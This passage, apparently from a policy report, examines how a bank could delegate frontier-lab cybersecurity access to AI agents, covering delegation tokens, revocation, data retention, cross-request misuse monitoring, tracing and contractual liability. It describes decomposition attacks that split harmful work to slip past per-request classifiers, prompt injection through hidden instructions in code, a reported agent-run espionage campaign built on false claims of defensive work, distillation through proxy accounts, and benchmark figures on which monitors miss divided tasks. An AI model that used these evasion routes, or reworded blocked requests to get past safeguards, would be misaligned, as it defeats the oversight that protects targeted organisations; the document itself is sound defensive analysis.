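With token exchange, canceling the orchestrator's token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. The standard allows a company to add this cancellation, but by default the code reader could keep working until its own token expired. The simplest protection is to issue tokens that last a minute or two, which requires many more exchanges.

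Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to withdraw a credential, all of which a macaroon can support. The issuer can make the credential expire quickly, require recent proof that it's still valid, check a central list, or split the permission so that the holder must keep collecting a missing piece. If the code reader needs a new statement from the bank's approval service every 30 seconds, the analyst can stop it within about that time by telling the service to issue no more. But the whole job also stops if the approval service fails.

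In Ibrahim and Li's system, the analyst deletes the link to the orchestrator. The next time any agent below the orchestrator requests access, the check fails because no chain leads back to the analyst. An agent that also works for a second analyst still has a chain to that person. Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain remains valid. This could be risky if the attacker's instructions are still in the shared agent's memory, so the bank should probably start a separate agent for each job.

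Canceling everything may also be excessive. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish between the authority an agent has received, *Dᵢ*, and the authority it can use at a given moment, *Eᵢ*(*t*). The second can never exceed the first:

*Eᵢ*(*t*) ⊆ *Dᵢ*

If the orchestrator shows signs of an attack, the code reader's credential stays valid, but the system can reduce what it permits. Likewise, if the code reader opens a file with hidden instructions, the system can reconsider the part of the orchestrator's work that depends on the code reader and leave unrelated subagents alone. If the system can't get up-to-date information about an agent that matters to the decision, it refuses the request by default.

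Khan and Syed work through examples but leave testing for later. They also assume that something outside their model detects the attack, and detection may be the hardest part.

None of these methods can undo what an agent has already done. If the exploit tester received a working exploit in the fifth minute, withdrawing its permission in the sixth doesn't delete the copy. A gateway that checks permission only when a request starts would also let a long model request run to the end after permission is withdrawn.

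### Standards and what labs accept

No lab appears to use any of these credentials to choose or limit an access tier. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on settings such as projects and workspaces. Workload Identity Federation comes closest, but its tokens don't record who delegated what.

A bank could still use delegation credentials internally. Its gateway would keep the lab's credential, check the macaroon or delegation token that an agent presents, and send the request to the lab with the right tier. The agents would never hold the lab's credential, but the lab would see only the bank's account and would have to trust the bank's gateway.

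The lack of a common format is a large part of the problem. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token that carries a delegation chain services can verify cryptographically. It reports that a software and AI identity project at NIST, the US standards agency, has flagged this gap as an obstacle for businesses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which people could reliably trace an agent's important actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and challenge them afterward.

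The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the token exchange standard, is the most active in this area. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 draft, explains how to apply existing standards to agents. Employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division helped write it, which shows some interest from the companies but doesn't mean OpenAI accepts such credentials for Daybreak. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page.

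Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. At a June meeting of its OAuth group, a participant who had asked Claude to find the drafts on agents and delegation reported 32 from the previous six months, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. Seven dealt with how delegation works, and the group discussed where they overlapped. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to name the agents in different kinds of tokens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover longer chains. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) draft, from August, covers agents that call tools or agents at other organizations, as the bank's report writer might. Charter text for the OAuth group now lists authorization for automated agents as a topic, so some of these ideas may eventually become a standard.

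According to *AI Identity*, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has worked on having agents exchange tokens instead of impersonating users. South also edited the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the paper covers the tools available today but treats delegated authority for highly autonomous agents as a longer-term question.

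### Dividing up "fewer refusals"

Even with a finished standard, the bank would face a problem specific to AI models, because part of a tier is harder to grant than access to one repository out of two, or permission to read code but not change it. Suppose the analyst wants a subagent to get enough help from the high tier to confirm a flaw, but not enough to write a full attack. The bank could put "confirm flaws only" in a macaroon, and nobody further down the chain could remove it, but the lab would still have to decide which requests count as confirming a flaw.

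South and colleagues distinguish between limiting the resources an agent can use and limiting the tasks it can do. Computers can reliably enforce limits on resources because resources can be named and listed. Tasks are harder to list, and a limit written in ordinary language may mean different things in different situations. They suggest having an AI translate the user's instructions into precise rules about resources, which the user then approves. This works for "only the payments folder" because that folder exists, but "only defensive requests" doesn't correspond to any resource a rule could name.

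The math doesn't help much here either, because the labs' tiers don't always have an agreed order from broader to narrower. Ibrahim and Li say that any system of narrowing needs such an order, and the rule in *Bounded Agents* needs lists that it can compare. Customers with Red, for example, still have to use Blue for some OpenAI models, so Blue isn't simply a narrower version of Red.

The AgentDojo results suggest that attacks can get through when the categories are too broad. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded despite the rules, 14 did so because they involved the same type of action as the user's real task. When an agent calls a model, nearly every request is the same type of action, since the agent sends text and gets text back. Whether the text is defensive depends on what it says and what someone does with the answer.

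Anthropic's lists of permitted work may be the best starting point. They already separate malware analysis and confirming flaws from writing exploits, but they describe what an organization may do, and a program can't put them in a token. To enforce them, Anthropic would need classifiers that could tell these kinds of work apart in each request, which would be difficult because a short exploit is sometimes the best way to confirm a flaw. Another lab might also divide the work differently, so the same token could permit different things at each lab.

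For now, the bank can choose which agent gets the high tier, how many calls the agent can make, how long its access lasts, and which test system it can reach. Within those limits, the exploit tester gets everything the tier allows, even if its job is to confirm a single flaw.

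## Detecting misuse spread over many requests, agents and accounts

Credentials can keep the code reader away from the high tier, but the lab still has to notice if someone uses the exploit tester to attack another company. Checking each request as it arrives works badly when an orchestrator has divided the task, because a piece of an attack can look just like a piece of a security test.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the bank's orchestrator and wants to break into a supplier. One subagent lists the supplier's servers, another looks up known flaws in their software, and a third writes code to test for one of those flaws. The bank's analysts request all three kinds of work every week for the bank's own systems. A classifier that checks one request at a time may miss the attack, because a single request may not show whose systems are involved or how the results fit together. When someone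 splits up a harmful task this way on purpose, researchers call it a decomposition attack.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

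The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software then gave subagents separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A real penetration tester would have told Claude the same thing as the operators, so Claude had no good way to check their story from the conversation. Anthropic's current vetting for its upper tiers would at least have tested the claim about their employers.

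Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it does not say which signals it noticed or how long the campaign had been running. Its investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying victims.

The pace of the requests was one sign that AI agents were doing the work. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several every second, which no human team could have typed. A fast pace is less of a warning sign today, because the bank's 84 agents could make 14 requests a second while doing nothing wrong.

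In a later analysis, Anthropic looked at 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It concluded that high-risk actors now stand out by their use of orchestration and no longer by technical skill. But many legitimate customers use orchestration too, so a lab can't treat it as evidence of misuse without looking at what the agents are doing.

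### A proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts

Misuse can also be spread over accounts that appear unrelated. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

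That comes to about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than the bank's agents could make in a minute. The companies got access through proxy services, which resell Claude without permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and also carried requests from unrelated customers.

Many of the prompts were ordinary requests for coding or data analysis, so a classifier looking for dangerous content would have had little to flag. Anthropic noticed huge volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a few of Claude's abilities. It linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated patterns. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running,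 before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Anthropic is the only source for the figures and attributions, and the companies it named are its competitors. It does give specific numbers and explain in general terms how it reached them.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them together, and it can require an account's owner to verify their identity.

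The same document describes the opposite problem, an account that looked like a single user but was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. So a lab that sees one account might be dealing with one person, a tiny part of a large operation, or a group of unrelated customers.

These cases involved models that anyone could buy access to. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos and no other malicious use of it between December 2025 and August 2026. Vetting may explain this, but Mythos also had far fewer users, and the outsiders who reportedly used it in April avoided requests that would attract attention.

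### What Anthropic stores and who can read it

Anthropic relies on its 30-day storage of Fable and Mythos traffic to connect requests made on different days. The storage rule applies to what it calls Covered Models, which are much more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. The list currently contains versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

The rule also applies when customers use the models through cloud platforms. It mainly affects businesses that had zero data retention, meaning the lab discarded their prompts and answers after processing them. These businesses can turn on storage only for the workspaces that use a Covered Model. The bank could let Anthropic store the exploit tester's traffic while keeping zero retention for everything else.

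Automated systems review the stored text. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. If the systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

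Anthropic hopes to catch, for example, a person who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt to try to get one past the safeguards. It also hopes to catch long campaigns of espionage or extortion, in which the individual requests reveal little unless someone examines them together.

Stored traffic can also reveal that credentials have been stolen. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Each request would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer, but a sudden change in that customer's activity might have revealed the theft. A 30-day record would cover that whole episode but only part of a campaign that lasted several months, although Anthropic can keep anything it has already flagged.

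### The privacy objection and the labs' replies

Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention because they handle confidential information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written when the retention requirement took effect in June, objected that the requirement overrode those agreements and left customers no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

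The GDPR restricts storing personal data but doesn't ban it, so contracts and internal policies were probably part of the problem. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients and updating contracts.

Security teams have an extra reason to worry about storage, because the exploit tester's conversations could describe flaws that the bank hasn't fixed yet and include working exploits for them. Anyone who broke into the store could use these to attack the bank.

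Anthropic replied that it never trains on business data without explicit permission, and that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it checks each interaction separately and then discards it. But as a concession, it now offers eligible customers the exemption for internal use, for a limited time. Some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own eligible business customers. The general offer covers Fable but doesn't mention Mythos, and the real-time classifiers still check exempt traffic.

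The exemption is meant to last until these customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic is introducing in phases from fall 2026. Under that system, customers keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts and can also hold the encryption keys, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer.

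OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction on its own. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

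| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI with keys only the customer has |
| What the lab's staff can see after a flag | The conversation, if they are approved reviewers | Nothing, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The type and severity of the activity |
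| Who investigates the text | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI |

Both systems answer much of the privacy objection, but they depend more on the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue. This should work well if an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the person reading the alerts is the one misusing the model, or if the whole company is a front. OpenAI's design has some protection against this because OpenAI still gets a signal and can restrict the account.

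Storing each customer's text separately could also make it harder to connect accounts across customers, which is how Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns. The labs may be able to compare flags or metadata instead, but their announcements don't explain how this would work or give any detection rates. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim because the company hadn't published the technical details. It also noted that even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires the company to report such material.

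### What happens when OpenAI detects suspicious activity

Under its own risk framework, OpenAI rates GPT-5.6-Cyber as High for cybersecurity and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. It applies extra automated monitoring to API models with either rating. If a customer's suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model, and requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. Whether one user or the whole organization loses access depends partly on the safety identifiers the customer sends.

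OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, which makes them harder to avoid but also prevents the bank from knowing how close its exploit tester is to being cut off. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system and may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

Every request from a customer with zero retention goes through an additional check. A single suspicious request can return the same `cyber_policy` error, and an answer that is already streaming can stop partway. OpenAI has to be stricter here because it can't read the request later.

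The thresholds apply to these customers too. OpenAI could presumably count flags without keeping the text that caused them, but the count stays at zero if someone divides a task so that no single request triggers a flag. Private Safety Processing is supposed to close this gap.

An orchestrator may not be able to tell whether a `cyber_policy` error means that OpenAI has blocked one request or withdrawn access to the model. Many programs automatically retry after an error, and an AI agent might reword the request first. To OpenAI, that could look much like a person rewording a prompt to get past the safeguards. The bank should probably program its orchestrator to stop at this error and ask an analyst what to do.

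### How well monitors recognize a divided task

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that an AI monitor did better when it looked at the most suspicious prompts in a user's history instead of at single prompts. The monitor's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed that the lab could trace all the prompts to one user.

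In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 AI-written transcripts of agents at work. Some transcripts contained harmful tasks split into parts, and others contained prompt injections that arrived through a tool. The table shows results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor and false alarms limited to 10%.

| What the monitor does | Divided tasks caught | Divided tasks first flagged at the right time | Prompt injections caught |
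|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the overall intent | 96% | 17% | Couldn't stay within the limit |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Over 99% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% | Over 99% |

Reading the whole sequence clearly helps to detect tasks divided across many requests. On these tasks, judging the agent's action works almost as well as judging the incoming messages, and it works much better against prompt injection, where the user's own messages are innocent. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues designed several monitors that judge the incoming messages. The simplest caught 94% of the divided tasks but did close to chance on the injections.

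A flag came at the "right time" if it fell between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it carried out the goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Early flags might suit a lab that only wants to look more closely, but a monitor that stops the agent this early could interrupt a lot of legitimate work. On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48% of the cases in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

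A false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for a lab's full traffic. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful. The best monitor in the table would catch nine or ten of them but could also flag 999 harmless jobs, so reviewers would have to check about a hundred harmless jobs for each harmful one.

Each transcript in that benchmark covers a single run. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) looked at attacks spread over many sessions. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of them ordinary work and half suspicious-looking. In a harder version, an AI model reworded parts of the attacks so that individual sessions seemed acceptable.

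| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Attacks caught in the harder version | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on suspicious-looking work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

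In the harder version, the monitor that read sessions separately missed twelve attacks, and a monitor that read the full log caught only five of those. Lack of space wasn't the cause, since the log always fit within what the model could read at once. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the few suspicious messages getting lost among a mass of normal work. Keeping a short memory of the most important messages helped with this.

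The test is small enough that one or two cases could change the comparison, and all the monitors used the same Claude model. But the false alarms should concern vetted customers in particular, because authorized penetration testing looks more suspicious than almost any other legitimate work.

### Counting by subagent, analyst or organization

Even a good monitor has to decide which requests belong together. Suppose a lab's classifier marks requests that seem slightly suspicious, and the lab investigates whenever one counted unit collects 50 marks in a day. The numbers here are invented. The bank's 12 analysts again have an orchestrator and six subagents each, and one day their traffic looks like this:

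- The first analyst is secretly attacking another company. The six subagents collect ten marks each, for a total of 60.
- The second analyst is running an authorized penetration test. One exploit tester collects 55 marks.
- The other ten analysts do routine work and collect three marks each, for a total of 30.

| Counted by | Highest count | Does the lab find the attack? | Who gets flagged wrongly? |
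|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | 55 | No, because the attacker's subagents have only ten each | The second analyst's exploit tester |
| Analyst | 60 | Yes | The second analyst, with 55 |
| Organization | 145 | It knows only that something at the bank looks suspicious | The 11 innocent analysts |

Counting by subagent is the worst choice here because it misses the attack and flags the authorized test. It is even less useful if the orchestrator starts a new subagent for every step, since each new subagent's count begins at zero.

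Counting by analyst works better, but only because one analyst is behind the whole attack. Suppose instead that an outsider has hidden instructions in a code library that all 12 orchestrators read, and the same 60 marks are spread evenly among them. The attack adds only five marks to each analyst's count. The lab would flag the second analyst, whose count is now 60, and find only an authorized test with a few odd requests mixed in.

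The organization's total is 145 in both cases, which exceeds the threshold. But the bank would have had 85 marks even without an attack, so the lab would flag it every day it ran a big penetration test. Raising the threshold to 100 would prevent those false alarms, but a bank ten times the size would still exceed 100 through routine work, and a small firm with one attacker and 60 marks would never reach it.

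None of the three counts would catch a proxy network. If the attacker spread the 60 marks over 20 fake accounts, each account would have three marks, the same as an analyst doing routine work. The lab would first have to link the accounts, as Anthropic did in the distillation cases.

A lab would therefore do best to count at several levels and compare each total with that customer's normal level. Knowing about authorized tests in advance would also help reviewers check whether the exploit tester had stayed on the approved system. But the lab can count by analyst only if the requests identify the analyst, and requests sent through a shared service account don't.

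## Tracing a harmful request back to a responsible party

When OpenAI flags a request as a possible attack, it can usually use its own records to trace the request to a customer's account. Tracing it further, to whoever or whatever caused it, requires the customer's records.

Suppose the bank runs its agents in a single Multi-agent request to GPT-6.2 Sol with Red turned on. The code reader starts its own helper, which writes a working exploit for a supplier's payment server that the bank has no permission to attack. OpenAI's monitoring flags the response.

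### From the request ID to the analyst

An investigator could work backward through seven records:

| Record | Who creates it | Who holds it | Can OpenAI verify it? | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | OpenAI | OpenAI and the bank | Yes | Nobody keeps the matching text |
| Project | The bank, in OpenAI's system | Both | Yes | Someone shares or steals the key |
| Service account | The bank, in OpenAI's system | Both | Yes, but not who gave the order | Several programs use one account |
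| Safety identifier | The bank | Both, but only the bank knows whose it is | Only that the same label appears again | The bank leaves it out |
| Agent path or subagent ID | OpenAI, if it runs the agents | Both | Yes, if it runs the agents | The bank's own software starts the agents |
| Orchestrator's log | The bank | The bank | No | Someone deletes or changes it |
| Analyst's login record | The bank | The bank | No | Analysts share a login |

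The request ID leads to the project because the program had to send a credential for that project. This rules out many people if the bank has followed the advice in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* and reserved the approved organization or workspace for internal security work. The credential may also identify a service account. OpenAI's *API Reference* lists API keys for individual service accounts, so the bank can tell its programs apart even if it hasn't switched to short-lived tokens.

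The safety identifier is supposed to identify the person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that is very hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person without knowing who it is. The bank can identify the person by hashing its 12 analysts' addresses and looking for a match. OpenAI could do the same if it knew the addresses, so a bank that wants to hide its analysts' names should add a secret to each address before hashing it.

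OpenAI can't check that the label is correct. The bank could send the second analyst's label with the first analyst's requests, by mistake or to protect someone. Labels are also optional, and the bank's software has to send them again for each API and session, so a developer who adds a new tool can easily forget to include them.

The agent path shows where the request came from within the job. In OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, the orchestrator is `/root`, and the helper might be `/root/reviewer/tester`. This path shows that the orchestrator started the reviewer, which then started the tester. OpenAI attaches the agent's name to each agent's output, so the bank can find out which agent produced the exploit. But the name doesn't limit what an agent can do, so an agent called `reviewer` can do much more than review code.

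To learn why the tester wrote the exploit, the bank needs the instructions the tester received and the text it read. OpenAI's sample code turns off storage of the response, so the bank's software has to keep the history. Part of that history is encrypted reasoning, so the bank may be storing evidence it can't read.

With the Agents API, the bank can look up the turn in which a command ran and find the ID of the subagent that ran it. An empty ID means the main agent ran it. The live event stream also shows which agent started each subagent, but OpenAI warns that the stream isn't a full transcript and may leave out what the agents told each other. The saved turns would be better evidence because they include each subagent's history.

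None of these records contains the analyst's name. The bank has to match the request ID with an entry in its orchestrator's log, and then match that entry with the login that started the job. If the orchestrator's developers didn't save request IDs, the bank might have to guess from the time of the request, which is difficult when 84 agents are working at once.

### Shared keys, outside products and deleted logs

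A shared key hinders tracing the most because it affects almost every later step. If all the bank's agents use the same key and send no safety identifier, OpenAI can't tell an analyst's work from a thief's. OpenAI's terms for US federal buyers (2026) forbid customers to share login credentials between users and require them to report unauthorized access promptly. But a rule against sharing is hard to enforce from outside, as the reported leak of Mythos through a vendor showed.

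If the bank's report writer runs in another company's product, the lab sees that company's account instead of the bank's. The lab has to ask the company which customer sent the request, and the company then has to ask the bank which analyst was responsible. Either one may have deleted its records or may refuse to share them without a court order.

A safety identifier can shorten this process if the company in the middle passes it on. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel, which routes requests to models from several labs, passes identifiers on. A developer sets one identifier, and Vercel sends it to OpenAI as `safety_identifier` or to Anthropic as `metadata.user_id`. The identifier stays the same if the request moves to another lab because a model is unavailable. For one type of request, Vercel cuts identifiers off after 64 characters, so two users whose identifiers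 differ only after that point would look like the same person.

When a request passes through models from two labs, neither lab can trace all of it unless their records share a common label. Suppose the orchestrator runs on Claude and sends the exploit tester's work to GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic has a record of the plan and OpenAI has a record of the exploit, but the two companies use different request IDs and accounts, so only the bank can match the records. Signed delegation records could link the two sets if both labs accepted that format.

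A lab can also lack access to the evidence when customers use its model through a cloud platform. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally had no access to customers' prompts or Claude's answers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. An investigator would have had to ask the customer or the cloud company for them. The newer requirements to share or retain data for restricted models reduce this problem.

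Deleted text is the hardest gap to fill. After the lab discards the prompt and answer, a request ID still shows that a request was made, but not whether the answer contained an exploit. The bank should therefore save the evidence as soon as it learns of a flag. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI tells customers to preserve request and response IDs, tool calls and their own application's records, and warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

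### How a safety identifier limits a suspension

While the bank investigates, OpenAI may cut off access to the restricted model. If the bank sends a separate safety identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organization's access.

OpenAI designed these labels for people, so a company that uses agents has to decide what each label should represent. For the bank's 12 analysts and their 84 agents, the choice makes a big difference:

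| What the bank labels | Agents a suspension could stop | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | Eleven innocent analysts lose access |
| Each analyst | 7 | The suspended analyst's legitimate jobs also stop |
| Each subagent | 1 | The orchestrator can start a replacement with a new label |

Labeling analysts is the best choice, and it is easy with Multi-agent because the request carries one label and all the subagents work inside that request. If the bank labels subagents instead, suspensions become nearly useless, and OpenAI may eventually suspend the whole organization because the problem keeps coming back.

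The bank could also undermine a suspension by giving the suspended analyst a new label. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, but it can't easily tell that a new label belongs to a blocked user. Its main protection is the threat to cut off the entire organization after repeated violations.

That guide covers the general checks that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which currently lead to blocks mainly for risky biology and chemistry requests. Under these checks, an organization that repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. If OpenAI is highly confident that one user has broken the rules, it blocks that user's label from its models and currently has no way to unblock it. A bank that used one label for all its agents could permanently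 lose that label because of one bad job.

The cybersecurity suspensions are milder. OpenAI describes them as temporary and refers to a seven-day period. Customers who believe a suspension is a mistake and need access sooner can contact support.

An appeal may be hard to argue if OpenAI doesn't identify the request that triggered the warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes building a tool that let users export their own account records and receiving an automated cyber abuse warning about a day later. The developer appealed and lost, and says the reply didn't identify the prompt, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future. This is one person's account of a warning in Codex, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI gets these decisions wrong or how it treats vetted customers.

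The same problem would be much worse for an analyst whose agents had sent thousands of prompts that day. OpenAI's *Safety* lists the contents of two kinds of notices that programs can retrieve. An alert about an agent's behavior includes the request ID and response ID. A "safety case", which is a notice of a warning or deactivation, identifies the affected user or other entity but has no request ID, and its reason can be blank. If the bank's suspension came with only a safety case, the bank would know whose agents to examine but not which request to defend.

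The bank could still make a reasonable appeal by sending the scope of the analyst's authorized test, proof that the system's owner agreed to it, and logs of the agents' activity around the time of the suspension. It can do this only if it has kept those records.

### The same request can have different causes

Suppose the bank's records are complete and the trail leads to the first analyst. That doesn't mean the analyst did anything wrong. At least four stories fit the same trail:

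| What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The analyst ordered an attack on the supplier | The analyst's original instruction |
| An attacker hid an instruction in the code | The file, and what the code reader did after opening it |
| The model misunderstood a legitimate task | A clear instruction to test only the bank's application, and no sign of tampering |
| A manager put the supplier's server on the list of test systems by mistake | The list, and a record of who approved it |

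OpenAI's misalignment monitoring might help with the third story. It reviews agents' reasoning and actions to check whether the agents are interpreting instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. But OpenAI says a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. The alert gives a broad category, such as possible unintended access to data, and usually a short description based on that category. Customers with zero data retention don't get this description, but some of their alerts include a more detailed, automatically generated explanation for a limited time. The monitoring also happens after the fact, so the agent may already have finished the action. Requests through OpenAI's older Chat Completions API aren't covered.

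The cause matters a lot to the analyst, who could be fired or prosecuted in the first story but probably not in the others. It matters much less under the bank's contract with OpenAI.

### What the bank promises OpenAI

As of August 2026, companies applying for OpenAI's program had to accept the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which adds to their ordinary contract with OpenAI. OpenAI has since renamed its application form *Request Daybreak Access* and may have changed the terms too, so customers should check the version attached to their own application.

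Under the August terms, the customer is responsible for "all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials". These credentials are the organization's ID, its API keys and the end-user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The definition doesn't list service accounts or short-lived tokens, but a request made with either would still come from the approved organization, so the clause very likely covers them.

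The bank is therefore responsible to OpenAI in all four stories. It isn't excused because a subagent acted on its own or an attacker had taken over the orchestrator. If it suspects that someone has used the credentials without permission or for an unapproved purpose, it must notify OpenAI immediately. It must also report material changes to the information in its application, so a bank that applied for 12 analysts working by hand and later gave the work to a thousand subagents would be wise to tell OpenAI.

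The addendum also includes an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the bank's credentials are involved in a breach of the addendum and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the bank must defend OpenAI and pay the resulting liabilities, damages and costs. The ordinary contract's limits on the customer's liability don't apply, so if a court ordered OpenAI to pay the supplier $2 million for the damage from the exploit, the bank would owe the full amount. Only government customers that can't legally agree to this are exempt.

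The indemnity covers less than the responsibility clause. It doesn't apply if the exploit tester damages only the bank's own systems, because there is no third-party claim. It probably doesn't apply if the exploit tester crashed the supplier's server during an agreed test while staying within the rules, because that use didn't violate the addendum. The case of a hijacked agent is less clear, but the addendum forbids unauthorized access and exploitation without requiring intent by the customer, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the bank had to pay.

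The indemnity protects OpenAI, not the supplier, which isn't a party to the contract and would still need its own legal claim against the bank, OpenAI or someone else. Although the indemnity has no cap, OpenAI can collect only what the customer is able to pay. A bank could probably pay $2 million, but a three-person security firm might go bankrupt and leave OpenAI with most of the bill.

Anthropic has a separate agreement, the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, for companies that serve customers through its program. OpenAI's terms don't show how Anthropic divides liability with those partners.

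### What agency law adds

The supplier's claim would depend on law that developed around human agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) examines how far that law can help, using agency law as a source of principles without arguing that it applies directly to AI. The bank's orchestrator is not an agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a leading summary of US law, because an agent has to be a person or an organization with legal rights and duties.

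The rules on subagents closely fit the bank's situation. Under the Restatement, an agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It can also appoint one in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

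The bank arguably consents to subagents in general when it turns on Multi-agent, but it less obviously consents to a code reader starting an exploit writer. The last part of the rule fails completely, because an AI orchestrator has no money and can't be responsible to the bank in any useful sense. If the law treated the orchestrator like a human middle manager, responsibility would stop at a piece of software.

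A principal can be liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the authority the principal had given or if the principal approved it afterward. A principal can also be liable if its negligence in selecting, training, supervising or controlling the agent caused the harm. Kolt suggests that a similar rule could cover companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

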